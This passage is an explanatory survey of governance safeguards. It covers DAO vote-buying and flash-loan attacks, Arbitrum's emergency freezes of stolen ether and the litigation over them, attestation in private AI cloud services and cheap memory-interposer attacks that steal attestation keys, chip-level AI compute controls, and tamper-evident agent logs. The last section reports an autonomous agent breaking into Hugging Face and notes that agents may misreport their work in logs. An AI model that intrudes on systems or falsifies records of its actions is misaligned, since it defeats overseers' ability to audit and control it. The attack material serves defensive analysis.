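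Many organisations still lack these protections. Of the 48 large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 24 vote directly on a blockchain, and nine of those let a change take effect as soon as it passes. The other 15 wait one to three days. Seven of the 48, including the exchange Uniswap, let anyone buy votes and had neither a veto authority nor a defence against last-minute voting.

### The price of a majority

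An attacker who buys tokens from people who do not vote needs slightly more than the number of votes usually cast, even if every regular voter opposes the proposal. Let $V$ be that number, $P$ the price of a token, $L$ the share of the purchase price that the attacker loses when reselling the tokens, and $T$ the value of what a majority can take. The attack is profitable if

$$T > L \times V \times P$$

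Suppose a DAO has issued 100 million tokens worth $2 each and has $30 million in other assets. In the sample that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, holders voted about 5 per cent of all tokens on average. At that turnout, an attacker could match the usual vote by buying 5 million tokens for $10 million. If the price halves after the attack, as it did at Tornado Cash, the attacker loses $5 million on the tokens but takes $30 million from the DAO.

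| Usual turnout | Cost of buying enough votes | Loss on resale at half price | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| 15% | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| 30% | $60 million | $30 million | None |
| 40% | $80 million | $40 million | Loss of $10 million |

These invented figures understate the cost, because buying so many tokens would drive up the price. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found that swaying most votes on the four platforms it examined would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But it also found that the three or four largest holders could together decide almost every vote without buying any more tokens.

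Smaller organisations may be more exposed. In March 2024 Ampleforth, a cryptocurrency project, held assets, not counting its own token, worth about five times as much as all the votes that holders had assigned. Someone with just over half of the votes could have taken about ten times what their share was worth. The main obstacle was finding enough tokens to buy, since the largest decentralised exchanges had less than a fifth of the number needed for sale.

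Borrowing votes costs far less than buying them. At a fee of 0.09 per cent, a flash loan of $1 billion costs $900,000, and Beanstalk's attacker used one to steal $77 million. Sun did not have to buy the exchanges' tokens to take over Steem either.

Attackers can also keep $V$ low by hiding their strength. In July 2024 a group bought or borrowed more than 680,000 tokens of the lending service Compound, about twice as many as other holders suspected. Two of its proposals failed, and fewer people opposed each new attempt. On the third, the group cast 82 per cent of the votes in favour during the last 34 minutes and won by fewer than 50,000 votes. The proposal would have put 499,000 of Compound's tokens into a fund linked to the group. The group dropped the plan after negotiations, and Compound then appointed someone with a veto.

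### Protection without slower repairs

Safeguards also delay honest repairs. At Uniswap, the delay before voting, the vote and the final wait add up to more than nine days. In September 2021 a faulty upgrade at Compound began paying some users far too many tokens, and the developers needed about seven days to pass a correction by vote. Meanwhile, anyone could read about the flaw and exploit it. Beanstalk had created its emergency function to avoid such delays. Auditing every proposal would add further delay, as Ronghui Gu of the security company CertiK conceded to Fortune, although he considered it necessary.

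The objection is strong against long waits, but it applies less to some other safeguards. Beanstalk could have kept its 24-hour emergency route and counted only votes that existed when the attacker made the proposal. That would have stopped the flash-loan attack without delaying repairs. Some safeguards add a delay only when something looks wrong. Angle, Origin and Frax, three other cryptocurrency projects, extend a vote by two days if it reaches its quorum late. Lido, a staking service, accepts only votes against a proposal during the last day of voting. Either rule would probably have defeated the late surge at Compound.

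An organisation can also separate the power to stop a program from the power to change it. A few keyholders could pause withdrawals within minutes, but a repair would still need a normal vote. Keyholders who abused this power could lock up users' money but not take it. Some blockchains also let an emergency council make the repair.

Beanstalk abandoned binding votes after the attack. Holders still vote, but any five of nine keyholders can change the program. According to Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures*, eight of the nine are anonymous and the ninth, known as Publius, chose them under a procedure that the holders approved. According to the same document, nobody can guarantee that the keyholders will carry out the holders' decisions.

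## Arbitrum's Security Council: an emergency power and the courts

Like Beanstalk, the much larger Arbitrum network lets a small group of keyholders change its software, but Arbitrum's token holders elect the group, which is called the Security Council. In 2026 the council twice used this power to move stolen money out of a thief's account without the thief's key.

Arbitrum One is a blockchain built on top of Ethereum that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum does. A set of programs on Ethereum, called its core contracts, controls the money and messages that pass between the two. Anyone who can replace those contracts can change Arbitrum's rules. Holders of the ARB token, who together make up an organisation called Arbitrum DAO, can do so by voting. A proposal takes about five weeks if all goes smoothly, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO the evolution of decentralized governance*.

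### Nine signatures out of twelve

The Security Council handles emergencies that cannot wait that long. ARB holders elect its twelve members, and any nine of them can replace a core contract immediately. Arbitrum's constitution, its written rules, allows this only in a security emergency and requires the council to publish a report afterwards. The constitution gives the example of a critical flaw that could seriously damage one of Arbitrum's own blockchains.

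The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a typical case. At 12:23 p.m. on 13 October 2025, the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, told council members about a software bug. The members installed a fix by 2:30 p.m., and no money was at risk.

Only the constitution limits the council to emergencies. The contracts on Ethereum check whether nine members have signed, but they cannot check why.

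### Moving the ether without its key

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have staked. On 18 April 2026 attackers sent a false message to the bridge that carries rsETH between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single verifier to approve messages (a 1-of-1 rule). The attackers received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million, and used it as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether from lending services, mainly Aave. Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, were in an account on Arbitrum.

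The council explained how it froze them in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Arbitrum's contributors prepared a transaction on Ethereum, and council members checked and signed it. The transaction then did three things:

1. It replaced the Inbox, the core contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, with a version that could name any address as the sender.
2. It sent Arbitrum an instruction that appeared to come from the thief's address, transferring the ether to a new address ending in 0DA0.
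3. It restored the original Inbox.

All three steps took place in one transaction, so nobody else could use the altered Inbox in between.

Sources disagree about the date of the freeze. The council's report puts it at 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, while The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) gives 20 April. The post ID of Arbitrum's announcement on the social network X encodes a posting time of 11:46 p.m. in New York on 20 April. The freeze therefore almost certainly happened at 11:26 p.m. on 20 April in New York, when it was already 21 April in Europe.

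No member could have done this alone, and the council announced it within half an hour. The Inbox's code was the same before and after, but Ethereum's records show both replacements. The thief had no chance to react, and an innocent account holder would have had none either.

### A power wider than its use

Supporters of the freeze argued that waiting for a vote would have meant losing the money. Arbitrum said that no other users were affected and that law enforcement had advised on the thief's identity, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. The council let ARB holders decide what to do with the ether. One member, Griff Green, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" before the freeze.

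In a reply to the council's report on Arbitrum's forum, Robby Greenfield drew a comparison with Aave, whose voters could not change its settings quickly enough after the theft. He said the delay left about $8 billion exposed to a chain of forced sales.

Greenfield approved of the freeze but made the most important criticism of it, that the power was "not scoped to recovery." The same nine signatures could move anyone's ether on Arbitrum for any reason. Nothing in the software prevents the council from adding the function again or using it to take the frozen ether out of the new address without a vote.

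Other forum users asked the council to publish a policy stating when a freeze is justified, who may request one and what the council must disclose afterwards. The constitution already required an emergency and a report, but it did not make clear whether a theft from another organisation counted as an emergency. Arbitrum itself was working normally in April. In its report, the council explained how members had frozen the ether but did not argue that the theft was an emergency under the constitution.

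Software could not easily enforce a tighter policy. Programmers could give the council a tool that only freezes accounts, perhaps for 30 days at a time. But nobody can predict where the next bug will be, so the council would still need the power to replace any core contract. It could use that power to remove the freezing tool's limits. In practice, the policy would depend on members' restraint and on voters' willingness to replace them.

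The power is also dangerous if someone deceives honest members. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the KelpDAO theft, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), by the London law firm Travers Smith, describes how the thieves posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own. They then got Drift's security council to pre-sign transactions that gave them control, and Drift had no time delay to stop them. At Arbitrum, deceiving nine signers could put every account on the network at risk.

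### Creditors of North Korea

On 25 April Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other organisations proposed giving the frozen ether to DeFi United, a relief fund for people who had lost money in the theft. Someone else claimed the ether before ARB holders had finished voting on the proposal.

The lawyer Charlie Gerstein posted a restraining notice addressed to "Arbitrum DAO" in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum. He represented families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea. Unchained puts those judgments at more than $877 million before interest. A federal court in Manhattan had authorised him to serve the notice, and he served it on 1 May. The notice stated that Arbitrum DAO appeared to have custody of North Korean property at the address ending in 0DA0. It forbade any transfer of that property and warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court.

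The families' lawyers relied on public reports that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, had carried out the theft. They argued that if it had, the ether belonged to North Korea and could go towards its debts. Aave LLC, a US company belonging to Aave Labs, asked the court to cancel the notice. It called the link to Lazarus unproven and argued that a thief does not own what he steals. A forum user told Gerstein that the notice would make one group of victims pay what North Korea owed to another.

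Voters also had to consider their own legal risk. The court papers classified Arbitrum DAO as a general partnership, according to ForkLog, and partners can be personally liable for a partnership's debts. Bankless warned in *Arbitrum DAO approves $70M ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* that moving the ether too soon could expose members to unlimited personal liability. One delegate, who votes on behalf of other holders, abstained because of the legal risk. Others voted yes but wanted the same promise of compensation for legal costs that the Foundation and the council had.

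The vote, a non-binding poll, closed about a week after the notice. 91 per cent of the votes supported the release, and nearly all the rest were abstentions.

On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett allowed ARB holders to hold a binding vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, on the condition that the restriction still applied after the transfer. Nobody who voted or took part would violate the notice, but Aave LLC could not use the ether until the court agreed. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* explains that the order did not decide who owned the ether. On 13 May the judge asked for more written arguments and postponed the next hearing, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026).

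The order changed who would control the money. The original plan was to send it to a wallet that needed signatures from any three of Aave, KelpDAO, the staking service EtherFi and the security company Certora. The revised proposal, Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), would send it to Aave LLC alone. One forum user objected that Aave LLC was "a much easier entity to control and sue" and suggested putting the ether straight into KelpDAO's bridge.

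L2BEAT's governance team, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, disagreed that outsiders had forced the decision. It voted yes and wrote that the DAO "was not compelled by the court to take this course of action." That is true in the sense that holders could have voted no and left the ether where it was. But they could no longer carry out the plan they had just supported without risking contempt, and the court had approved only a transfer to Aave LLC.

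### An operator that can override can be ordered to

The oldest of the three judgments dated from 2010. While the ether was in the thief's account, the families had little hope of collecting it, because the court could neither find the thief nor sign with the thief's key. After the freeze, an organisation with a public forum, elected officers and well-known voters controlled the ether. The families' lawyers now knew whom to serve, because the council had shown that it could move the money.

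The New York notice only required the DAO to leave money where it was, but an English court has ordered an operator to use its power. In February 2022 thieves took about $320 million from another bridge, Wormhole, and later deposited some of it with Oasis, a lending service. In 2023 an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto obtained a High Court order that required the company behind Oasis to recover the money without the thieves' keys. The company used a known vulnerability in its own software to do so. The court could order this because the company was able to do it, even though Oasis had apparently never intended to have such a power.

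Travers Smith concludes that courts may also order people who take part in a blockchain's governance to return assets, and that how much control those people have will matter more than whether they call themselves a DAO. The firm acted in an earlier case, Tulip Trading, in which a company argued that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to help it regain access to its coins. In 2023 the Court of Appeal decided only that the argument deserved a trial. The Oasis order was against a single company, and Arbitrum's council is twelve people, so there is still limited evidence from either case that a court could compel the council to make a new freeze.

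The council needs nine of its twelve members to act, which gives it some protection from the courts. A court would need nine members to obey in order to force a freeze, but only four to prevent one, because the remaining eight could not act.

An operator with no override is less exposed to such orders, much as Schelling's house buyer was safe from pressure to pay more once he could not afford to. Binance has been pursuing stolen bitcoin with court orders from Abu Dhabi and notices sent as Bitcoin transactions, but as Thompson (2026) notes in *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*, no central operator can freeze the coins.

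Exposure to the courts also has advantages. Ethereum Classic's supporters had objected in 2016 that blockchain communities have no judges or appeals, and the New York court gave both sides a hearing that the council had not held. Courts could also help an innocent person whose account is frozen by mistake, since Travers Smith warns that investigators might trace stolen money to the wrong account. But a court with enough influence over the council's members could also make them freeze a political dissident's account.

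### The second freeze

The council used the same method again after the theft from Binance. At 8:08 p.m. New York time on 29 October 2026, it moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB from an address linked to the thieves. The override worked even though the thieves had put a program in control of the account, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The override also used up the account's next transaction numbers, which cancelled any transfers the thieves had already signed under those numbers.

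| | KelpDAO, April | Binance, October |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen on Arbitrum | 30,766 ether | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB |
| Approximate value | $71 million | $31 million |
| Share of the whole theft | 24% | 0.5% |
| Time from theft to freeze | More than two days | About a day at most |
| Proposed recipient | A relief fund, later Aave LLC | Binance |

The frozen ARB also carried voting rights. A change to Arbitrum's core contracts needs at least 150 million votes to pass, and the thieves had held almost half that number.

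On 5 November Binance asked ARB holders to return all the frozen funds. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the terms. Three Binance companies would compensate the Foundation, council members and Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum, for any legal losses, without limit. Delegates, who had asked for similar protection in the spring, would not be covered. The process would pause if a court order blocked the transfer.

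A court was involved before voting ended. Binance had obtained a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order in Abu Dhabi in November, and the Arbitrum Foundation was among the parties it pursued there. On 1 December Binance's lawyer told the court that Binance and the Foundation had reached an agreement in principle, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). But the Foundation could not hand over the money unless ARB holders approved.

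By 2 December the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour, enough to meet the quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December. A delay of at least 18 days follows any approval, so Binance could not receive the money before 22 December.

Returning the money needs another override. The proposal would alter the Inbox again, send a transaction in the name of the address ending in 0DA0 and then remove the added function. This time, ARB holders would authorise the override in advance, and users would have weeks to object.

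### Whether the exception is becoming routine

The council took at least four emergency actions between October 2025 and October 2026. Two were repairs. The second, described in the council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026), fixed a flaw in a contract that helps carry out ARB holders' votes. The other two were the freezes, only about six months apart.

Two freezes are too few to establish a trend, and both followed exceptionally large thefts that investigators linked to North Korea. But the first freeze made the second easier to justify, and the second was faster, perhaps because members already had a tested method. The second also protected less money, and its main beneficiary, Binance, had promised to cover its customers' losses itself. The next victim can cite both cases. If the council refuses to help, it will have to explain why someone who lost $2 million deserves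 less help than Binance. Gnosis Chain's critics raised a similar problem when they asked which thefts would lead to a fork.

During the vote in May, a delegate called for "a standing policy" on assets the council freezes. Accounts of the October freeze do not mention one, and Binance proposed its own terms for compensation and court orders. Such a policy could set a minimum loss, a standard of proof and a deadline for returning or releasing the money. It would not stop nine determined members, but voters and judges could compare what the council did with what it had promised.

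Another forum user defended the arrangement as a sensible middle course between no emergency power and unlimited, unaccountable power for administrators. The user argued that the council had acted narrowly and in public, and had left the final decision to a vote. The freeze was narrow, although the council's power is broader than that. The claim that the power is public is stronger, because Arbitrum's rules described the council before anyone needed it. One supporter called it "a feature WE ALL KNOW ABOUT," but Travers Smith suspects that some users had not known the council could move money without a key.

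Elections help, but only people who hold ARB can vote, and many users of the network may hold none. Even so, users of Arbitrum One can find out who has the power and see when they use it, whereas Oasis's customers had no reason to expect that its operator could empty their accounts. Other companies use Arbitrum's software to run their own blockchains. Each chain's owner controls its upgrades, and the software does not require elections.

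## Private Cloud Compute and AI chips: hardware that proves what it runs

Anyone can read Arbitrum's core contracts on Ethereum and see when the Security Council replaces one, but people who send an email to a company's server for an AI model to summarise can't see what the server does with it. The company may promise not to keep the email, but its administrators can usually log in to the server, copy its memory or install software that records everything. End-to-end encryption, in which the company never holds the key, doesn't solve this because the model needs the unencrypted text.

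Reproducible builds don't help either, because they don't reveal which program a distant server is running. That is the purpose of attestation.

### From a key in the chip to a refusal

Attestation takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique key pair into the chip and issues a certificate for it, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains. The private key is supposed never to leave the chip.
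2. When the machine starts, it hashes its software, piece by piece, and stores the hashes where later programs cannot change them. Apple does this on its own devices for the firmware and the operating system. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the measurements and a public key that belongs to the running software.
4. The client, such as a phone, checks the signature and the certificate and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts its data to the software's public key. If not, it sends nothing.

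Suppose the storage firm offers to search customers' files on its server, using a program with the hash c84. Ben, the administrator, installs a version with the hash 3fa that also copies the files. The chip signs a statement containing 3fa, so the customers' computers don't connect. If Ben changes 3fa to c84 in the statement, the signature no longer matches.

The server also has to keep Ben out while the approved program runs. Many processors therefore offer a protected area, or trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. *Gyokuro* (Nakatsuka, Dutly and colleagues, 2026) describes attestation as proving that the protected area is genuine and which code is inside it. Attestation doesn't show that the code is harmless, so somebody still has to inspect the program behind c84. Also, anyone who obtains the chip's private key can sign whatever they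 like.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the system.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical barriers protect the data, without relying on outside components such as load balancers |
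| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no way round the protections, even during an outage |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot pursue one chosen user without attacking the whole system |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it |

The third requirement sets the system apart from Arbitrum and the root key ceremony, which both have emergency procedures. Apple left out debugging tools, general-purpose logging and remote shells, which let administrators log in and type commands. Only measurements and log entries of types specified in advance can leave a server. A server cannot load new code while it is running, and each restart destroys the encryption key for its data volume. Administrators normally use remote shells and debugging tools to fix serious faults, so Apple has accepted that some repairs will be harder.

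Before sending a request, the phone gets a short list of available servers. It checks that each one has a certificate from Apple and that its measurements appear in a public transparency log of approved software. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use token authorizes the request without identifying the phone's owner.

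Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a few servers. Hiding the sender's identity stops the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to those machines. If an attacker controls $c$ of $N$ servers and each request goes to one at random, the chance that at least one of a person's $r$ requests reaches a compromised server is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right)^r$$

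If 10 of 10,000 servers were compromised, the chance of reaching at least one of them would be 0.1 per cent for one request but about 63 per cent for 1,000. The attacker would therefore be quite likely to read something from a frequent user eventually, but it would arrive among thousands of other people's requests, and the attacker would have to recognise the user from the text alone.

### What outsiders can inspect

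Apple promises to publish the software image of every version it uses. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download a version and run it on a Mac. Apple also publishes the source code of some important components. It offers up to $1 million for serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that escapes attestation.

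Apple can log a software version up to 90 days before publishing its image for inspection, or less if the related software updates come out sooner. A version logged on 1 March could therefore handle people's requests until 30 May before any outside researcher had seen it. Phones reject unlisted software, but they can accept a listed version that nobody outside Apple has examined. Making phones wait until an image had been public for two weeks would give outsiders time to object, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

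Five researchers in Germany tested the live service between December 2025 and March 2026. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol and found no sign that the model's answers depended on earlier requests. They also found differences between Apple's description and the servers' behaviour:

- Each device holds a long-lived token, which it exchanges for batches of single-use ones. The researchers overwrote the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, and the servers still accepted it. The published source code contains a check that should have rejected it.
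- The servers accepted the same "single-use" token between two and five times.
- Apple's documentation describes a check that the two kinds of token belong together. The researchers swapped tokens between two Macs, and everything still worked.

These faults didn't expose anyone's messages, since the checks mainly protect Apple against people who overuse the service. But they show a limit of attestation. The servers were presumably running a listed version the whole time, so their measurements would have matched the log even though their behaviour differed from the source code. Researchers can't check for such differences by rebuilding the software, because Apple publishes only part of the source and its builds aren't reproducible. They have to study the compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

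Dittmar and colleagues also found that users have no setting to keep all requests on the device and that the device does not tell them when it contacts the servers. Summarising a short note was enough to make the device contact the servers.

### What still rests on Apple

Apple designs the server chip, certifies its keys, writes the server software, runs the log, and writes the phone software that checks all of this. One dishonest engineer would have trouble bypassing the system, because a secret change to the server software would produce a measurement that is missing from the log. Apple as a whole could add a hidden channel to the chip, which would not change the software's measurements. It could also ship a phone update that skips the check. Researchers might find that change, but Dittmar and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the phone's programs to learn what they do now.

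Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing the case and switching on a tamper sensor. The server receives a certificate only after several Apple teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of these controls. As with the audits of the root key, the operator chose and paid the examiner.

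The arrangement changed in June 2026, when Apple began running some requests in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers use Intel processors, Nvidia AI chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps a public ledger of every machine involved. Hardware from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software on any component that could leak personal data. Phones still accept only software that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the underlying server software so that outsiders could inspect it.

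The new arrangement is stricter in one respect, because Apple no longer makes every part and Google cannot choose the software. But Apple introduced it before all the protections were in place, and planned to add the rest gradually over the summer.

### Google and WhatsApp

Google's Private AI Compute has similar aims but a different chain of trust. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review for the security company NCC Group, describes a version in which the phone checks that the server can use a particular secret key. Borg Prime, a Google system, verifies the server's attestation and issues a permit, and a second Google system uses the key only for servers with a permit. Google's phones therefore rely on Google to have checked the server's measurements, which Apple's phones compare with a public log themselves.

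The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well against rogue employees. It does not protect them if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue a permit to an altered server. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable. An AI chip must process readable data, so whoever builds the chip can add a way to copy that data. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but AI models need millions to billions of times more computation than those methods can handle today.

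That argument applies to the chip, but not to the log or the permits. Google publishes a hash of each server program in the log before using the program. But at the time of the review, only Google and auditors it gave internal access could verify that the servers were running those programs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promised that outside experts would later be able to inspect the attestation evidence. The reviewers also could not tell whether the log included all the settings that affect security. A program with an approved hash can behave differently if someone changes a settings file that isn't measured.

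Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They did not examine chipmaker AMD's protected-memory platform, on which much of the system depends. They also noted that Google could identify users by working with Cloudflare or Fastly, which run the relays that hide users' internet addresses. They thought this would most plausibly happen through a court order.

Meta announced WhatsApp's counterpart, Private Processing, in April 2025. It runs on AMD processors and Nvidia chips. WhatsApp compares a server's measurements with a ledger kept by Cloudflare, an outside company, so Meta would need Cloudflare's help or an altered version of the app to get an unlisted program accepted. Two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, have reviewed the system for Meta.

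| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the log of approved software | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| Who compares the server with the approved list | The phone | Google's internal systems | The app |
| Who has examined the system | Independent researchers, and an auditor for server preparation | NCC Group | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |
| Main hardware | Apple chips; since 2026 also Intel, Nvidia and Google | AMD and Google | AMD and Nvidia |

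WhatsApp's log is the most independent, although Cloudflare checks only that a program is listed in it. Apple gives researchers the most to inspect.

Google's service is also about to hold data for longer. The 2025 design discarded a user's data at the end of each session, so somebody who broke in could read only the requests passing through at the time. In September 2026, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced a persistent memory layer. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way to give assistants continuity across devices. A memory that lasts for years is a more valuable target, and its keys have to remain usable after restarts and software updates.

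### A $50 device between processor and memory

All these systems assume that nobody can read a server's protected memory or steal its signing key. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection on widely used server processors. Each used a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Type of memory | What the attackers gained |
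|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | The contents of memory protected by Intel's SGX, and a way to deceive AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | Less than $1,000 | DDR4 | An Intel processor's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys from a program in AMD's protected memory |

The processors encrypt what they write to memory, but to save time they always encrypt the same data at the same location the same way, so repeated patterns leak information about the contents. TEE.fail also showed that stolen Intel keys undermine Nvidia's protected mode, because a client relies on the processor's statement to know that the AI chip is attached to a trustworthy machine.

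Nakatsuka and colleagues observe that most attacks on protected hardware try to read its secrets, and few try to change what it runs. The difference matters little for attestation because the signing key is itself a secret, and anyone who reads it can make an altered server look like an approved one.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to protect against physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. A hospital that rents a server, for example, mainly fears remote attacks by hackers and dishonest administrators, and it relies on the cloud company's locks and guards to keep intruders away from the machine.

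The reply fails when attestation is supposed to bind the cloud company itself, because the guards work for that company. Suppose the storage firm's directors want to read customers' files. They take one server out of its rack, extract its key, and run the file-copying program on any machine they choose. Then they use the key to sign a statement that this machine is running c84. Customers' computers receive a valid certificate and an approved hash, and the public log contains nothing unusual. One engineer with access to the server room might be able to do this alone. People outside the company would have no warning and probably no evidence afterwards.

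Apple, unlike Intel and AMD, plans for attackers with physical access to the hardware. Its own server chips also have their memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no socket for a device like those used in 2025. This rules out the cheap attack, but a well-equipped laboratory, such as one of Apple's own, might still be able to attack the chips.

The servers in Google's data centres are a harder case because they rely on the Intel and Nvidia protections that TEE.fail undermined. Apple says it does not rely on those protections alone. If two independent manufacturers vouch for a component, a thief with only an Intel key could not forge both statements. But if the second statement comes from Google's Titan chip, Google makes one safeguard and guards the building that houses the other. Apple's ledger of machines would not help much either, since the compromised server would be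 a genuine, listed one. Apple would need its own inspectors in the building, or a second manufacturer with no connection to Google.

Demand for protected hardware has kept growing. In November 2026 TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that Google had paired its first confidential AI chip system with AMD processors, probably because its audited protection software runs only on that type of processor. A newer processor may resist the 2025 attacks, but customers who want the hardware to bind Google itself still need to know whether the processor's maker promises protection against someone with physical access to the machine.

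### Chips that enforce rules on their owners

Attestation shows a client what a machine is running, and the client decides how to respond. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes AI chips that enforce rules themselves. A company or country could then prove, for example, that it was keeping to a limit on AI training without revealing its models or data.

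The design has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip and monitors whether the owner's use of the chip follows a set of rules. In the version that Petrie and Aarne examine most closely, data passes through an "interlock", which lets the guarantee processor inspect it directly and block work that breaks a rule. The enclosure surrounds both chips and protects them against tampering. The guarantee processor's design and software would be open to inspection, so that owners could check that it was not spying on them.

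The rules have to be changeable, because nobody knows which limits will make sense in five years. But if the owner could change them alone, the chip would bind nobody, and if the manufacturer could, every owner would depend on it. The proposal therefore requires several parties to consent. Suppose three governments, the manufacturer and the owner each hold a key, and any change needs four of the five. An update might go as follows:

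1. One party publishes the source code of the new rules.
2. The others inspect the code, build it themselves and compare hashes.
3. Those who agree sign the hash.
4. The owner loads the new rules and the signatures onto the chip.
5. The guarantee processor installs the rules if it finds four valid signatures. Otherwise it keeps the old ones.
6. The chip then attests to the rules it is enforcing, so the other parties can check that the owner has installed them.

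No single party could change the rules, and if the chip also enforced a waiting period, outsiders could read a change before it took effect. But any two parties could block an urgent repair, and any four could impose any rule on the fifth, including one that switched off its chips. Like Arbitrum's contracts, the guarantee processor would count signatures but could not check why the parties had signed, and people can sign something they don't understand, as the keyholders at Bybit did. If all five agreed, they could remove every limit, which matters if the rules are meant to protect people who hold no key.

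An AI chip's enclosure would be harder to secure than any casing described so far, because the person trying to open it might be the chip's owner. The root key's signing devices sit in a guarded room that their owner wants to protect, whereas an AI chip would sit in its owner's data centre, possibly for years, and that owner might be a government with excellent laboratories. A tamper-evident enclosure works only if inspectors visit and know what an untouched one looks like. A stronger version would detect an attempt to open it and erase the chip's keys, but a false alarm could then destroy expensive hardware. The attacks of 2025 also show that the enclosure would have to cover every connection that carries secrets, including those to memory outside the chip. The rules would not apply to chips that companies had already bought unless somebody fitted them with the new parts.

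Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes making such controls mandatory. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in switch to disable chips would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit. The proposal partly addresses this risk by dividing control among several keyholders and opening the design to inspection. But a flaw in the guarantee processor could still affect every chip with that processor, and the keyholders would need a way to fix it before attackers exploited it.

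The 2025 papers describe designs and technical options, not a finished device. So far, companies have adopted reporting more readily than enforcement in their commercial products. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate where its chips are, which could help detect smuggling. Customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler can leave it out.

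## Tamper-evident records of what AI agents do

Attestation can prove which program a server is running, but the same AI agent can behave differently each time it runs, so customers also need a record of what it did. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as programs that read files, send emails or make payments. The model writes a request, called a tool call, and a program around the model, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result. The harness usually writes this record too.

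Investigators cannot always recover such logs. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over five days. Brian Kuan told Help Net Security that, according to Hugging Face, only some of the agent's logs survived.

A record of an agent's actions is trustworthy only if neither the agent nor its operator can falsify it. Something other than the agent has to write the record, because an agent that misreports its work, or that an attacker has hijacked, could put the same falsehoods in the log. The record also needs separate protection against edits by the operator, who may be liable for what the agent did and so have a reason to change it.

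### One call missing from 1,000

Suppose the storage firm uses an agent to email customers about their files. One day the agent makes 1,000 tool calls, each to send one email through an outside mail company. Call 412 sends a customer's contract to a stranger. The firm's directors want to hide this, so they tell Ben, the administrator, to remove the call from the agent's log.

If the log is plain text, Ben can delete one line and nobody can tell. If the firm keeps a hash chain, he also has to recompute the 588 hash values after the deleted record, as he did with the three-record log. The customer then receives a valid chain of 999 calls.

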